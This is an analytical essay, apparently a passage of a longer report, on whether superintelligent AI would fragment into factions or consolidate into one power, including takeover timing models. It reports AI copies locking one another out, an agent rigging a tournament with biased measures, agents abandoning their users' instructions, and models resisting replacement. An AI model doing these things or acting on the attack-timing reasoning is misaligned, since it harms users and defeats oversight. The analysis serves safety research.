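Communication delays matter more the faster a mind thinks. Suppose a signal takes 10 minutes to travel between two sites, each with a mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human. In that time, each mind does as much thinking as a human would in 10,000 minutes, or about a week. Asking a question and getting an answer takes the equivalent of two weeks. The delay would be noticeable even between data centres on opposite sides of the Earth, since a signal in optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to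 get there, equivalent to more than a minute and a half of human thinking.

In a week without contact, a mind could make a plan and act on it, but it would have little time to acquire new values. Many human employees go that long without speaking to head office, usually without their goals changing. At least in the short run, delay is therefore more likely to give the two minds different information than different goals.

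As a simple model of drift over longer periods, suppose that each day of thought moves an agent's values by a small random step of size *s*. After *n* days of thought, two copies that drift independently will typically be about *s*√(2*n*) apart. If they continually compare values and correct the differences, but each comparison is a week of thought out of date, *n* is about 7 and the gap stays near 3.7*s*. If they go a calendar year without comparing, *n* is 365,000 and the gap reaches about 850*s*. If local conditions pushed each copy steadily in its own direction instead of at random, the gap would grow in proportion to *n*, and would be about 52,000 times as large after a calendar year without correction as after a week of thought.

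So in this model, the parts' goals diverge mainly because nothing corrects them, and a delay of a week has little effect. But delay could make correction harder. A mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast also has 1,000 times as much to report every hour. If the connection can't carry it all, the sites have to send summaries, which lose information.

### Tivy's argument that parts become factions

Wolf Tivy argues in *God Hates Singletons* (Palladium, 2023) that shared ultimate values would not keep the parts of a superintelligence united. A system that governed the world would need specialised parts, just as states need armies and intelligence agencies. It would also need to pursue rival ideas about what works. Tivy's example is the choice between building things with something like modern industry and building them with self-replicating nanotechnology. Reasoning alone may not settle this, so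 the system would have to build both and compare them. The two would then compete for space and resources, and each would have people or agents whose plans depended on it.

Tivy concludes that such parts become political factions whose "practical incentives are irreconcilable". A ruler cannot solve this, because factions left alone learn to evade the ruler, and supervising everything they do moves their conflicts into the ruler's own mind. A system that rules the world also has no outside enemy to force the factions to cooperate. Each faction tries to gain independence, and they sometimes go to war, which destroys any values that don't help with winning.

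The weak step in the argument is from shared values to irreconcilable incentives. Officers in an army and a navy may both want to defend their country, but they also have careers, pensions, friends and pride, and each service tends to promote people who protect its budget. These interests explain why disputes between services often continue after everyone has seen the same evidence. A part that cared only about the result for the whole system would give up its budget once it learned that another part could use it better.

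Tivy's argument therefore needs a reason why AI parts would acquire something like a career. One possible reason is that developers train each part to succeed at its own task, whatever happens to the rest. Another is that the system gives computing power to the parts that won the most of it in the past and shuts down the others. The surviving parts would then be good at winning computing power, whatever else they valued.

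Human minds are also a weak comparison. People often have conflicting desires, but this may be partly because they learned to hide desires that their society punished and never lost them. A system that developers trained for one purpose would have less cause for such conflict, though a language model that has to satisfy users with opposite opinions might have more. People with mixed motives also run companies for decades, so a mind can pursue a goal effectively even when it is far from unified.

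States show that large organisations are never perfectly united. But a country's armed services often compete without going to war with each other, and a singleton in Bostrom's sense can contain plenty of rivalry as long as nobody can defy the highest authority. Tivy needs the stronger claim that a state with no rivals will always break up. We can't test this against history, because no state has ever ruled the world. Empires have broken up, but some did so in disputes over who should succeed a dead ruler, and a system that can restore itself from a copy may not have that problem.

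Tivy also appeals to theorems by Gödel, Löb and Tarski, which limit what a formal system can prove or define about itself. Researchers ran into these limits when they tried to design agents that could prove their own stability or cooperate by reading each other's source code. The theorems make a guarantee of permanent unity much harder to obtain, but they don't imply that the parts will fight. Two sites can check that they run the same program by comparing files, without proving everything the program will ever do.

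His best argument is that values such as liberty become unclear as the people who hold them change the world. Suppose that every part of a superintelligence has the instruction "keep humans healthy", and that some humans later replace most of their brains with electronics. One part might count them as human and another might not, even if both had copied the instruction correctly and shared all the facts, because the instruction never covered this case. The parts could avoid a split by agreeing in advance on who decides such questions, just as courts decide how old laws apply to new cases. This works only while the parts accept the decision-maker's authority.

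Tivy thinks that no single system could rule for ever, but that AI with general abilities would still cause human extinction if it worked.

### Reasons to preserve a common goal

An agent that wants something has a reason to keep wanting it. If a system that makes paperclips expects to care about stamps next year, it can predict that the change will leave the world with fewer paperclips. That is bad by its present standard, so the system will try to prevent the change. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have tendencies of this kind unless something explicitly counteracted them, and Bostrom later developed the argument. For the same reason, a system would want its sub-agents to share its goal.

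Omohundro also expected self-improving systems to make their goals more precise. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he describes a machine that likes both chess and checkers and has to decide how much weight to give each, which it could record in a utility function. A precise record would help a system detect when one of its parts had begun to use different weights.

The argument depends on how the agent evaluates its future. If it judges a plan by the goal it has now, it will avoid changing that goal. If it judges the plan by whatever goal it would have afterwards, it may switch to one that is easier to achieve. An agent that wants to keep its goal may still fail to, because it doesn't notice slow drift or doesn't know how to extend the goal to a new situation.

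Goal preservation can also entrench a split, because a sub-agent that has already drifted has the same reason to protect its new goal, even from the system that created it. Hao and Ho found something similar on a small scale. Models that had learned to identify with their preferences, whatever these were, rejected a proposal to replace them 24 percentage points more often than the original models did. So the drive that Omohundro described favours division rather than unity unless the system corrects its parts early.

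### Exact copies and resets

Digital storage makes it easy to prevent drift caused by random errors in a stored goal. Suppose a system keeps three copies of its goal and uses the majority value for each bit. If each copy of a given bit is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. With *p* at one in a million, that is about three in a trillion. More copies would reduce the risk further, and nothing in human families or governments comes close to this accuracy.

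The method protects a goal only if the system stores it separately from everything else. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that large minds could easily keep their values separate. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that when parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may change too, and that finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

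Resetting agents to a saved state avoids the need to find differences in their motives. Shulman imagines "superorganisms", groups of emulations that are willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared aim. The group would test copies of an emulation in staged situations and inspect their software. If it trusted the emulation's motives, it would save that emulation and run as many copies as it needed. It would delete each copy after a short period of work, before its values had time to change, and replace it with a fresh one. Any number of workers could then have the same motives for as long as the group kept the saved state.

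Distance is not a major obstacle to these resets, because a site on Mars could store the saved state and perform them itself. It could not wait for Earth to send a replacement after each day of thought, which lasts 86 seconds at 1,000 times human speed. Earth would only have to trust the site to keep performing the resets.

Language-model agents already resemble Shulman's workers in some ways, since a developer can start each session from the same weights and end it when the task is done. But if a new copy reads the notes left by earlier ones, it inherits some of the drift that the reset was supposed to remove. Without the notes, it has to relearn the current state of the job. If that takes two hours, a copy deleted after ten hours spends 20% of its time relearning, and one deleted after four hours spends half.

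Hanson thinks the larger drawback of a group relying on a single saved emulation would be lost innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs may each learn something valuable, and merging what they have learned into one mind may be hard. The group would have a worker that was good on average but worse at each job than a specialist. Shulman instead expects superorganisms to outcompete emulations that care about their own survival, because copies that don't object to deletion can always work from their most productive state and can take part in risky experiments on themselves.

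Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on the work. Short, standard tasks favour resetting copies, while long projects that depend on local experience favour letting them keep changing. Hanson accepts that workers trained for the same range of jobs would probably all be copies of one emulation and would share values more easily, but he sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation. He points out that values are more alike within one brain than within a species, and within a firm than within a nation. On his view, a large system might contain several blocs of like-minded copies, divided by occupation.

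### Training the parts to cohere

Another reply to Tivy is that training would gradually make the sub-agents' goals more compatible. If developers reward a team for its joint result, a sub-agent that worsens that result by winning a dispute also lowers its own reward. Contradictory goals waste effort, so training should tend to remove them. Training might also favour the sub-agent with the most stable goals until that sub-agent controlled the others.

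This would give the parts compatible goals but would not merge them into one mind, since specialised parts can still be cheaper and faster. Even compatible goals depend on the right kind of reward. If developers reward a coding agent for finished code and a security agent for every fault it reports, training will teach each to succeed at its own job and may teach them to obstruct each other. Training also works only for the situations it includes. Parts that cooperate in every exercise may never have faced a real shortage of computing power, or a message from another part that might be forged.

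Deciding which part gets priority is also a problem. Suppose the part that designs factories controls the budget and becomes obsessed with a design that no longer matters. The system can't correct this unless the other parts can overrule it, but that power gives each of them a reason to take control of the budget whenever it believes its own work is more important. Good training could make them use the power well, but nobody can specify in advance exactly how much priority each part should have in every situation.

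### Copies with incompatible instructions

The clearest evidence of conflict between copies comes from an experiment in which Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program in three different languages. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and the program ran on a fourth. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs with each model.

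In some runs, one agent won by force, which meant locking the others out, for example by removing their access to the machine. In others, all but one agent became passive and refused to continue. A run could also end in a truce, which required all three agents to agree on a settlement. Some runs reached none of these outcomes.

Runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98% of the time. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually reached some kind of resolution within two hours.

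The figure for Mythos 5 makes its agents look more peaceful than they were. In some runs with both Mythos models, one agent locked out the others, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. That agent had already won, and the truce depended on it changing its mind. Anthropic points out that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a tournament to find out which language produced the best-performing program. The agent using Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and it won. The losers accepted the result and gave up control of the program, although this meant abandoning their users' instructions. Tivy expects parts with rival technologies to fight because they can compare the technologies only by building them, but here the losers conceded once the programs had been built and compared.

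Giving identical copies different assignments was enough to make them fight. But Anthropic built the disagreement into the instructions, so this is no evidence that copies with the same assignment would come to value different things. A superintelligence could avoid such conflicts by giving its parts compatible assignments, or by telling them whom to ask when assignments clash. It might still give conflicting orders by mistake, as large organisations sometimes do.

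### Copies that act too much alike

In other experiments by Anthropic, copies behaved too similarly. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that chose the same name for their branch of the code, several agents in a writing workshop gave their first story the same title, although nobody had suggested a subject. Agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone does so. Although they could talk to one another, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

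In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000.

These results count against the idea that copies quickly start to behave differently. Copies with the same weights and similar circumstances made similar choices even when they had thousands of options. But the experiments were short, and the agents had little chance to learn different things. Anthropic expects agents in the wider world to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and run on different models.

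Agents can also behave alike without sharing an interest. Each agent in the queue wanted its own jobs to go through, and they blocked one another because they all used the same approach.

### When each side would be right

Tivy's prediction is most plausible for a system whose parts spend years learning from different experiences, rarely compare their values, and survive only if they win resources from one another. Separate interests would then be likely even if every part had started with the same values. The prediction is least plausible for a system whose parts all aim at one outcome that means the same thing at every site, and which can inspect its parts and replace them before they can resist. Staying unified would make such a system slower to learn and less free to adapt, but these disadvantages would matter less if it had no close rivals.

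Between these extremes, the answer depends on how fast values change when agents learn, and existing experiments barely measure this. To measure it, researchers could start with many copies that have the same goal, let each learn from different work for a long time, and then give them all the same information and the same choices. The choices would have to have no effect on any copy's own position, so that no copy had a private reason to prefer one option. The researchers would also need to know how often a single copy changes its answer when asked twice. If the copies disagreed with one another more often than that, their values would have diverged. The goal-drift studies, the test of self-concept and Anthropic's experiments each lack at least one of these steps.

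## Estimating whether one agent would defeat the others

Agents with separate interests stay separate only as long as none can overpower the rest. Bostrom calls this power a decisive strategic advantage. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes his definition, a "level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination", and proposes a more specific one, under which the leader has an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. If "moves" means attacks, two agents with perfect defences would each meet the second definition but not Bostrom's, because neither could dominate the other.

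A large lead can also fall short of domination. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which is about rivalry between states, describes a "subnuclear dominance" that would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. It contrasts this with a "strategic monopoly" on power, which would leave rivals at the state's mercy. Only the strategic monopoly would create a singleton.

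### Reasons to attack early

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to get rid of others that are strong enough to thwart it. The strongest agent has a reason to do so soon, because a weaker rival may later overtake it.

Waiting has advantages too, since the agent can gather resources and improve its plans. Whether it should wait depends on whether its strength grows faster than the competition. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of defeating everyone else today. In a year its plans would be twice as likely to work, but there would be three times as many equally strong contenders. Its chance would fall to about 3.3%, so it would do better to attack now, although it would almost certainly lose. On this reasoning, weak agents that expect others to overtake them have the strongest reason to hurry, and people would probably see several failed attacks before a successful one. The competition could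 also come from the agent's own developer. Developers replace their models every few months, and an agent could treat its successor as a rival if the successor had slightly different goals.

But a leader does not always attack. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders cared about many things besides supremacy. An AI agent with one overriding goal might not be restrained by other concerns.

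### Reasons a lead may not be enough

Even the first superintelligence might not gain a decisive strategic advantage. According to *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), a rival may make its own breakthrough if the leader's progress takes long enough, and a small lead usually gives little power over rivals of similar ability. Later improvements may also come in smaller steps, which would help others catch up. But even a rival that watches the leader closely needs time to switch to a better method, and the leader might win in that time.

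A country could also lead in developing AI without leading in its use. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) compares this possibility with the Industrial Revolution, when new technologies spread gradually through economies. If advanced AI spread the same way, a country that adopted it quickly might gain more than the country that developed it first. Superintelligence is the clearest case for a decisive military advantage, but even that advantage would depend on what rivals had.

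Rivals can also act together against a leader. An agent with 30% of the world's computing power might beat any single rival with 10%, but lose to seven of them at once.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turned part of this problem into a calculation in their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*. They think several superintelligences would probably be safer for humans than one, partly because some of the several might be aligned even if most were not. Their model has two AI agents, a leader and a follower, and four lengths of time:

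- Takeoff time, *T*, runs from the moment an agent comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals freely and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time, *L*, is the gap between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- Attack time, *A*, is how long an agent needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time, *D*, is how long an agent needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

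An attack permanently disempowers an agent that has not completed its defence, and fails against one that has. If the leader's takeoff begins at time 0, the leader can attack at *T* + *A*. The follower begins at *L* and completes its defence at *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader therefore wins if

*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels out and leaves

*A* < *L* + *D*

The follower can lose even if defence is faster than attack, because it starts later. If an attack takes 20 days and a defence takes 15, a follower that starts 10 days late isn't ready until day 25 and loses.

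The simplest version of the model assumes that there are only two agents and one round of conflict. The leader can only attack, and the follower can only defend. Both know who is ahead and act as soon as they can, but neither knows what the other has chosen to do. They cannot bargain their way out of the conflict, and the three times fully determine the outcome.

Takeoff time cancels out only because both agents take equally long. If the follower copied the leader's methods and finished its takeoff 30 days faster, that would have the same effect as cutting the lag by 30 days.

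Bostrom had argued that the shape of the takeoff also matters. In his example, takeoff lasts a year, with nine slow months followed by three fast ones, and the leader is six months ahead. The leader becomes a strong superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the fast stage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that this makes no difference in their model, where an attack's success depends on whether the follower has finished its defence and not on how capable the attacker is. They accept that the shape could matter if relative capability affected the outcome. Relative capability probably would affect it, because a defence that stops an equally capable attacker may not stop a far more capable one.

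### Two ways to get a probability

Nobody knows the three remaining times, but we can estimate how likely each ordering is. The leader is sure to win if attack time is shorter than either lag time or defence time, because it is then also shorter than their sum. In an example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, lag probably lasts months, attack and defence take days, and defence takes roughly half as long as attack.

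| Order, from longest to shortest | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Leader wins |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Leader wins |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Leader wins |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Leader wins |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The first four cases add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, because the leader can also win when attack takes longest. For example, an attack time of 10 is shorter than a lag of 6 plus a defence time of 5.

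The other method gives each time a probability distribution. If the times are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), then *L* + *D* − *A* is also normally distributed. The leader wins if this total is above zero. In one example, the means are 15 for lag, 30 for attack and 3 for defence, and the leader has a 0.3% chance of winning.

A slower defence makes the leader more likely to win. Suppose the mean defence time is 10, and *L*, *D* and *A* each have a standard deviation of 3. The mean of *L* + *D* − *A* is 15 + 10 − 30 = −5, and its standard deviation is √(3² + 3² + 3²), or about 5.2. Zero is 0.96 standard deviations above the mean, so the leader wins about 17% of the time. With a mean defence time of 15, its chance would be 50%.

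The leader's chance also depends on how much the times vary and whether they vary together. If every standard deviation in the 17% case were 6 instead of 3, the chance would be about 32%. If the standard deviations stayed at 3 but attack and defence times were perfectly correlated, perhaps because both depend on skill at finding software flaws, it would be about 5%. Two people who agree on all the averages could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of six.

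### Changing the assumptions

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein first consider the leader's decision whether to attack. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, leaving the follower alone at 20, and a failed attack at 0. It would attack if it thought its chance of success was above 20%. If the follower could punish a failed attack so severely, for example by retaliating or ending trade, that the leader valued failure at −100, the leader would need a chance above 60%. The follower's decision is simpler. Its worst outcome is being caught without a defence, so it should prepare one if there is any real chance of finishing in time.

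The authors think that letting both agents choose between attack and defence changes little. The follower's attack would beat a defending leader only if *L* + *A* < *D*, and the follower would risk destruction if the leader attacked first. The authors expect the leader to attack rather than defend because a failed attack would leave it about as well off as a successful defence. This is hard to reconcile with their point that a failed attack might bring retaliation, which would give the leader good reason to defend if it were severe.

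Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be six months ahead or six months behind has less hope of attacking successfully and more reason to fear being attacked, so defence becomes more attractive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest limiting what each agent knows about the others' capabilities. Political scientists often say the opposite about states, that better information helps prevent war. It does this by helping the two sides strike a bargain, which is not possible in the model.

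More agents also favour defence. To rule alone, an attacker has to beat every rival, and it may have to divide its resources among them. If it had an independent 90% chance against each of ten rivals, it would beat all ten only about 35% of the time. But if all ten ran similar software, one attack might work against them all, and the chance of beating all ten would stay close to 90%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore favour variety among AI systems, though they admit that variety could make it harder to align them all by the same method.

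They also suggest restricting the agents' resources, which can help the follower even if it slows attack and defence in the same proportion. Suppose an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50, and the follower starts 51 units after the leader. The follower is ready at 101, so the leader just wins. If attack and defence both take 50% longer and the lag stays the same, the follower is ready at 126, before the attack finishes at 150.

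The paper discusses the other four assumptions only briefly. Two of them probably matter a great deal: that outcomes are certain, and that the agents cannot reach an agreement instead of fighting.

### Self-improvement and the length of the lead

The model also leaves out how much stronger the leader becomes while it is ahead. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every *d* months, and the follower improves in the same way *L* months later. The leader is then always 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower. With a three-month lead, that ratio is 1.2 if doubling takes a year, 8 if it takes a month, and about 8,000 if it takes a week. Self-improvement therefore makes a short lead decisive only if the doubling time is much shorter than the lead.

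Early accounts of runaway self-improvement often imagined an AI doubling its abilities within hours or seconds. Training a new model currently takes months, and building new chips and power plants often takes longer. If the leading agent can improve only by training successors, a three-month lead may put it just one generation ahead. Changes to the software around a model, such as its tools and memory, can be made much faster, but it is unclear how far they could raise its abilities.

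The doubling time may not stay constant. If each improvement made the next one harder to find, the follower would gradually close the gap in relative terms. If each improvement sped up the next one enough, the doubling time would shrink and the leader would pull away.

The leader would still have to turn its greater capability into control before its rivals caught up. Sabotaging a rival's data centres might take days or weeks. Winning control of governments through elections, or buying up most of the world's chips, would probably take years, and the rivals would keep improving during that time.

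### Gaps between developers

In late 2026, the measured gaps between developers were a few months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the best closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier open-weight models had similar gaps at release, including 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

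Other measurements roughly agree. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on offensive cyber tasks, which are closer to what an attacker would need. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this gap has stayed roughly the same.

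The leading companies' models also have similar scores. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 53 each (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Epoch AI compares its average gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is clearly better, but probably not by enough to take over a world full of copies of GPT-5. Leads of this size don't look decisive at present levels of ability.

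These gaps are only a rough guide to the model's lag time, the time between two takeoffs. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader stopped releasing its best models, public scores would make the race look closer than it was. Theft could make the race closer than public scores indicate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that if an American company soon trained an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. A thief with the weights and enough chips would have almost no lag.

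### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence on self-improvement comes from an eleven-week investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

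The estimate depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

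Some forecasters nevertheless take the result very seriously. Lifland and colleagues now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). That threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

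Faster research doesn't necessarily lengthen the leader's lead. If rivals follow the same path three months later, the lag is still three months, but once research moves twice as fast, those three months contain what used to be six months of progress. The Lag-Attack-Defense model would give the same answer unless the extra capability also changed attack or defence times. If only the leader sped up, its lead would grow quickly. A leader that started three months ahead and moved twice as fast as its rival would be 15 months ahead after a year, measured at the rival's pace.

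At least one rival reports a similar effect. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was a major factor in the recent gains of its Gemini models (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). If several developers speed up together, one of them is less likely to pull far ahead, though a small difference in their rates could still produce a large gap over time. Progress at twice the historical pace is also much slower than a doubling of capability every week.

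### Inputs that remain guesses

Attack time and defence time are the weakest inputs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue from cybersecurity research that the attacker has the advantage when both sides invest little. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has a 1% chance of finding the flaw that the attacker will use. The advantage may move to the defender as both sides invest more, because the defender can eventually find and repair nearly all the flaws.

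Defenders have to find a flaw and then get the repair to every user. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which the model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six releases of Firefox from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped. In this case, AI shortened the time needed to develop an attack.

Breaking into a browser is still very different from permanently disabling a rival superintelligence. The rival might have copies in several countries, staff who could disconnect its machines, and a government prepared to retaliate. No experiment has measured how long an attacker would need to overcome all of that.

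The doubling time of self-improvement is also uncertain, partly because estimates of how much AI helps now vary widely. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project was weighing estimates of the coding speedup from AI that ranged from 1.04 times to 4 times. It is even harder to know how a future agent would value victory, failure and peace, since that would depend on training that has not happened yet.

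Lag time is the best measured of the inputs, but it isn't enough to determine whether the leader would win. With a lag of 90 days and a defence time of 10 days, the leader wins if it can attack within 100 days. A purely digital attack might take a week, so today's gaps between developers would be long enough for the leader to win. If the attacker first had to build its own factories and power supply, it might need ten years, and a 90-day lag would hardly matter.

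## Estimating whether separate agents would combine into one

Agents that can't defeat one another might still agree to merge by building a joint successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. Humans who had relied on the agents to check one another would then face a single power.

### What two agents gain by merging

Suppose agents A and B want different things and hold 100 units of resources between them. A war would destroy 30 units and leave A with 42 and B with 28. If they instead built a joint successor that spent 57 units on A's goal and 43 on B's, each goal would get 15 more units than after a war.

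The successor needs one goal that combines the two. If *u* is A's utility and *v* is B's, the usual proposal is that the successor should maximise a weighted sum:

*w* × *u* + (1 − *w*) × *v*

This form has a mathematical justification. If the agents can also agree to lotteries, then any outcome where neither can gain without the other losing maximises some weighted sum of their utilities.

The weight *w* depends on what each agent could get by fighting. Suppose each agent's utility is the logarithm of the resources spent on its goal, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. The successor then does best by spending 100*w* units on A's goal and the rest on B's. A prefers this to war if *w* is above 0.42, and B prefers it if *w* is below 0.72. A weight of 0.57 shares the savings from avoiding war equally. If A were stronger, so that a war would leave it with 56 units and B with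 14, the acceptable range would run from 0.56 to 0.86, and a weight of 0.71 would share the savings equally.

Merging is harder if every extra unit is worth as much as the last, because the successor would then spend everything on the goal with the larger weight. A and B could instead hold a lottery that gave A a 57% chance of getting all 100 units. Both would still do better on average than by going to war, but the loser would have a strong reason to break the deal.

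In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) compares AIs choosing whether to trade or merge with two companies making the same choice. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with each other's secrets. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company has to keep a larger staff working for the owners' benefit and not their own. AIs could avoid this problem too, by designing a successor with the goal they had agreed on. They would give it all their information and assets, and would need to check its goal only once, while building it. Dai concludes that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

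### Honesty and enforcement

An agent can gain by misleading its partner before the merger. In the example, suppose B convinces A that a war would leave A with 30 units instead of 42, while B would keep 28. An equal split of the apparent savings would give A 51 units and B 49, so B gains 6 units by bluffing. An agent could even change its goals to improve its bargaining position, for instance by becoming willing to fight over small losses. A superintelligence might detect some of this from records of how its partner was trained, but the partner would be trying just as hard to hide it.

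Enforcement matters even when both sides agree on the facts. Suppose A has a 90% chance of winning a war against B. To avoid the damage of fighting, they could roll a ten-sided die and let B keep its independence if it lands on one chosen number. But if B won the roll, A could attack anyway, which would reduce B's overall chance of staying independent from 10% to 1%. A jointly built successor could solve this problem if A and B transferred everything to it and shut down, because A would no longer be there to attack. They would have to watch the construction together and transfer resources gradually, so that neither could seize everything partway through.

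Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can change themselves. A group of them could all adopt the same combined goal, with a trusted third party confirming that everyone had done so. Dai pointed out that this process might stop before producing a singleton, because once only two blocs remain, there is no third party left.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, an American and a Chinese superintelligence jointly build a third party, a new AI called Consensus-1, whose main purpose is to enforce a treaty between them. This purpose takes precedence over any later orders or attempts at retraining. Consensus-1 is less than a full merger, because it only has to enforce the treaty, not pursue everything both sides want. But if nobody could defy it, it would still make the world a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The scenario is a story about one possible future, so it isn't evidence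 about whether two rivals could build an AI that both trusted.

Current AI systems are far from being able to combine into one agent. A language model has no separate utility function that someone could extract and average with another model's. Two models could train a successor on a mixture of their judgements, but neither could confirm which goals the successor had learned.

### A committee or a single maximiser

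Perhaps agents could get most of the benefits of cooperation while keeping their own goals. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) gives a counterexample to a common argument against this, which is that any system that doesn't maximise a single utility function will waste resources or let others exploit it. In the example, a committee changes its pizza order only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so they refuse to swap a pizza with one topping for a pizza with the other, but they would swap either for a pizza with both.

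No ordinary utility function over toppings describes this committee. If pepperoni and mushroom had equal scores, the committee would accept a swap in either direction, and if one had a higher score, the committee would always swap towards it. The committee does neither, yet nobody can exploit it, because a trader would have to lead it through a series of swaps that ended where it started, minus a fee, and some member would veto one of the steps.

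Wentworth generalises from this example. If a system chooses among a finite number of options and its preferences never run in a circle, some committee with a unanimity rule has the same preferences. Financial markets work somewhat like this, since traders accept only deals that leave them no worse off. The market has no single utility function, because its choices depend on how wealth came to be distributed among the traders. The argument assumes that outcomes are certain, and that committee members vote on one swap at a time without making contracts about future votes.

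Wentworth later changed his mind about the conclusion. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he credits Nate Soares with persuading him that committee members can usually do better by signing contracts that turn the committee into a single maximiser. The example has two people, John and David, who value three toppings differently:

| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
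| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the swap to anchovy, and David vetoes the swap to pepperoni. They end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half, which is worth an average of 1.5 to John and 2 to David. Both would gain from a contract in which each gave up his veto, because they would then have anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, which is worth an average of 2 to John and 2.5 to David.

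If the chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni came up three times as often as the other swap, David would lose from this contract. They could solve this by randomising the contract so that David gives up his veto with a probability of one in three. This would keep the total amount of anchovy the same and turn some mushroom into pepperoni, so both would gain again.

A contract of this kind is possible whenever the group prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. Members have a reason to keep signing contracts until no such case remains, and by then the group behaves as if it had one utility function.

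The argument assumes that members can't break their contracts, that bargaining doesn't collapse over how to divide the gains, and that members expect the same offers. If David expected frequent chances to get pepperoni and John expected few, there might be no probability that satisfied both, although they might be able to add a bet to the contract. New information could also change what each option is worth, so the contract would have to specify how to respond to it.

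The most doubtful assumption is about foresight. John and David look only one swap ahead when they vote, but consider the whole future when they sign the contract. This makes sense if a designer or a training process fixes their preferences in advance, but less sense for a superintelligence. A committee that could foresee both swaps would accept anchovy on the way to pepperoni without a contract. Without that foresight, it would never learn what it had missed. So contracts often give a group a reason to act more like one agent, but capable agents may be able to avoid the waste and still keep their vetoes.

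### Programs that read each other's code

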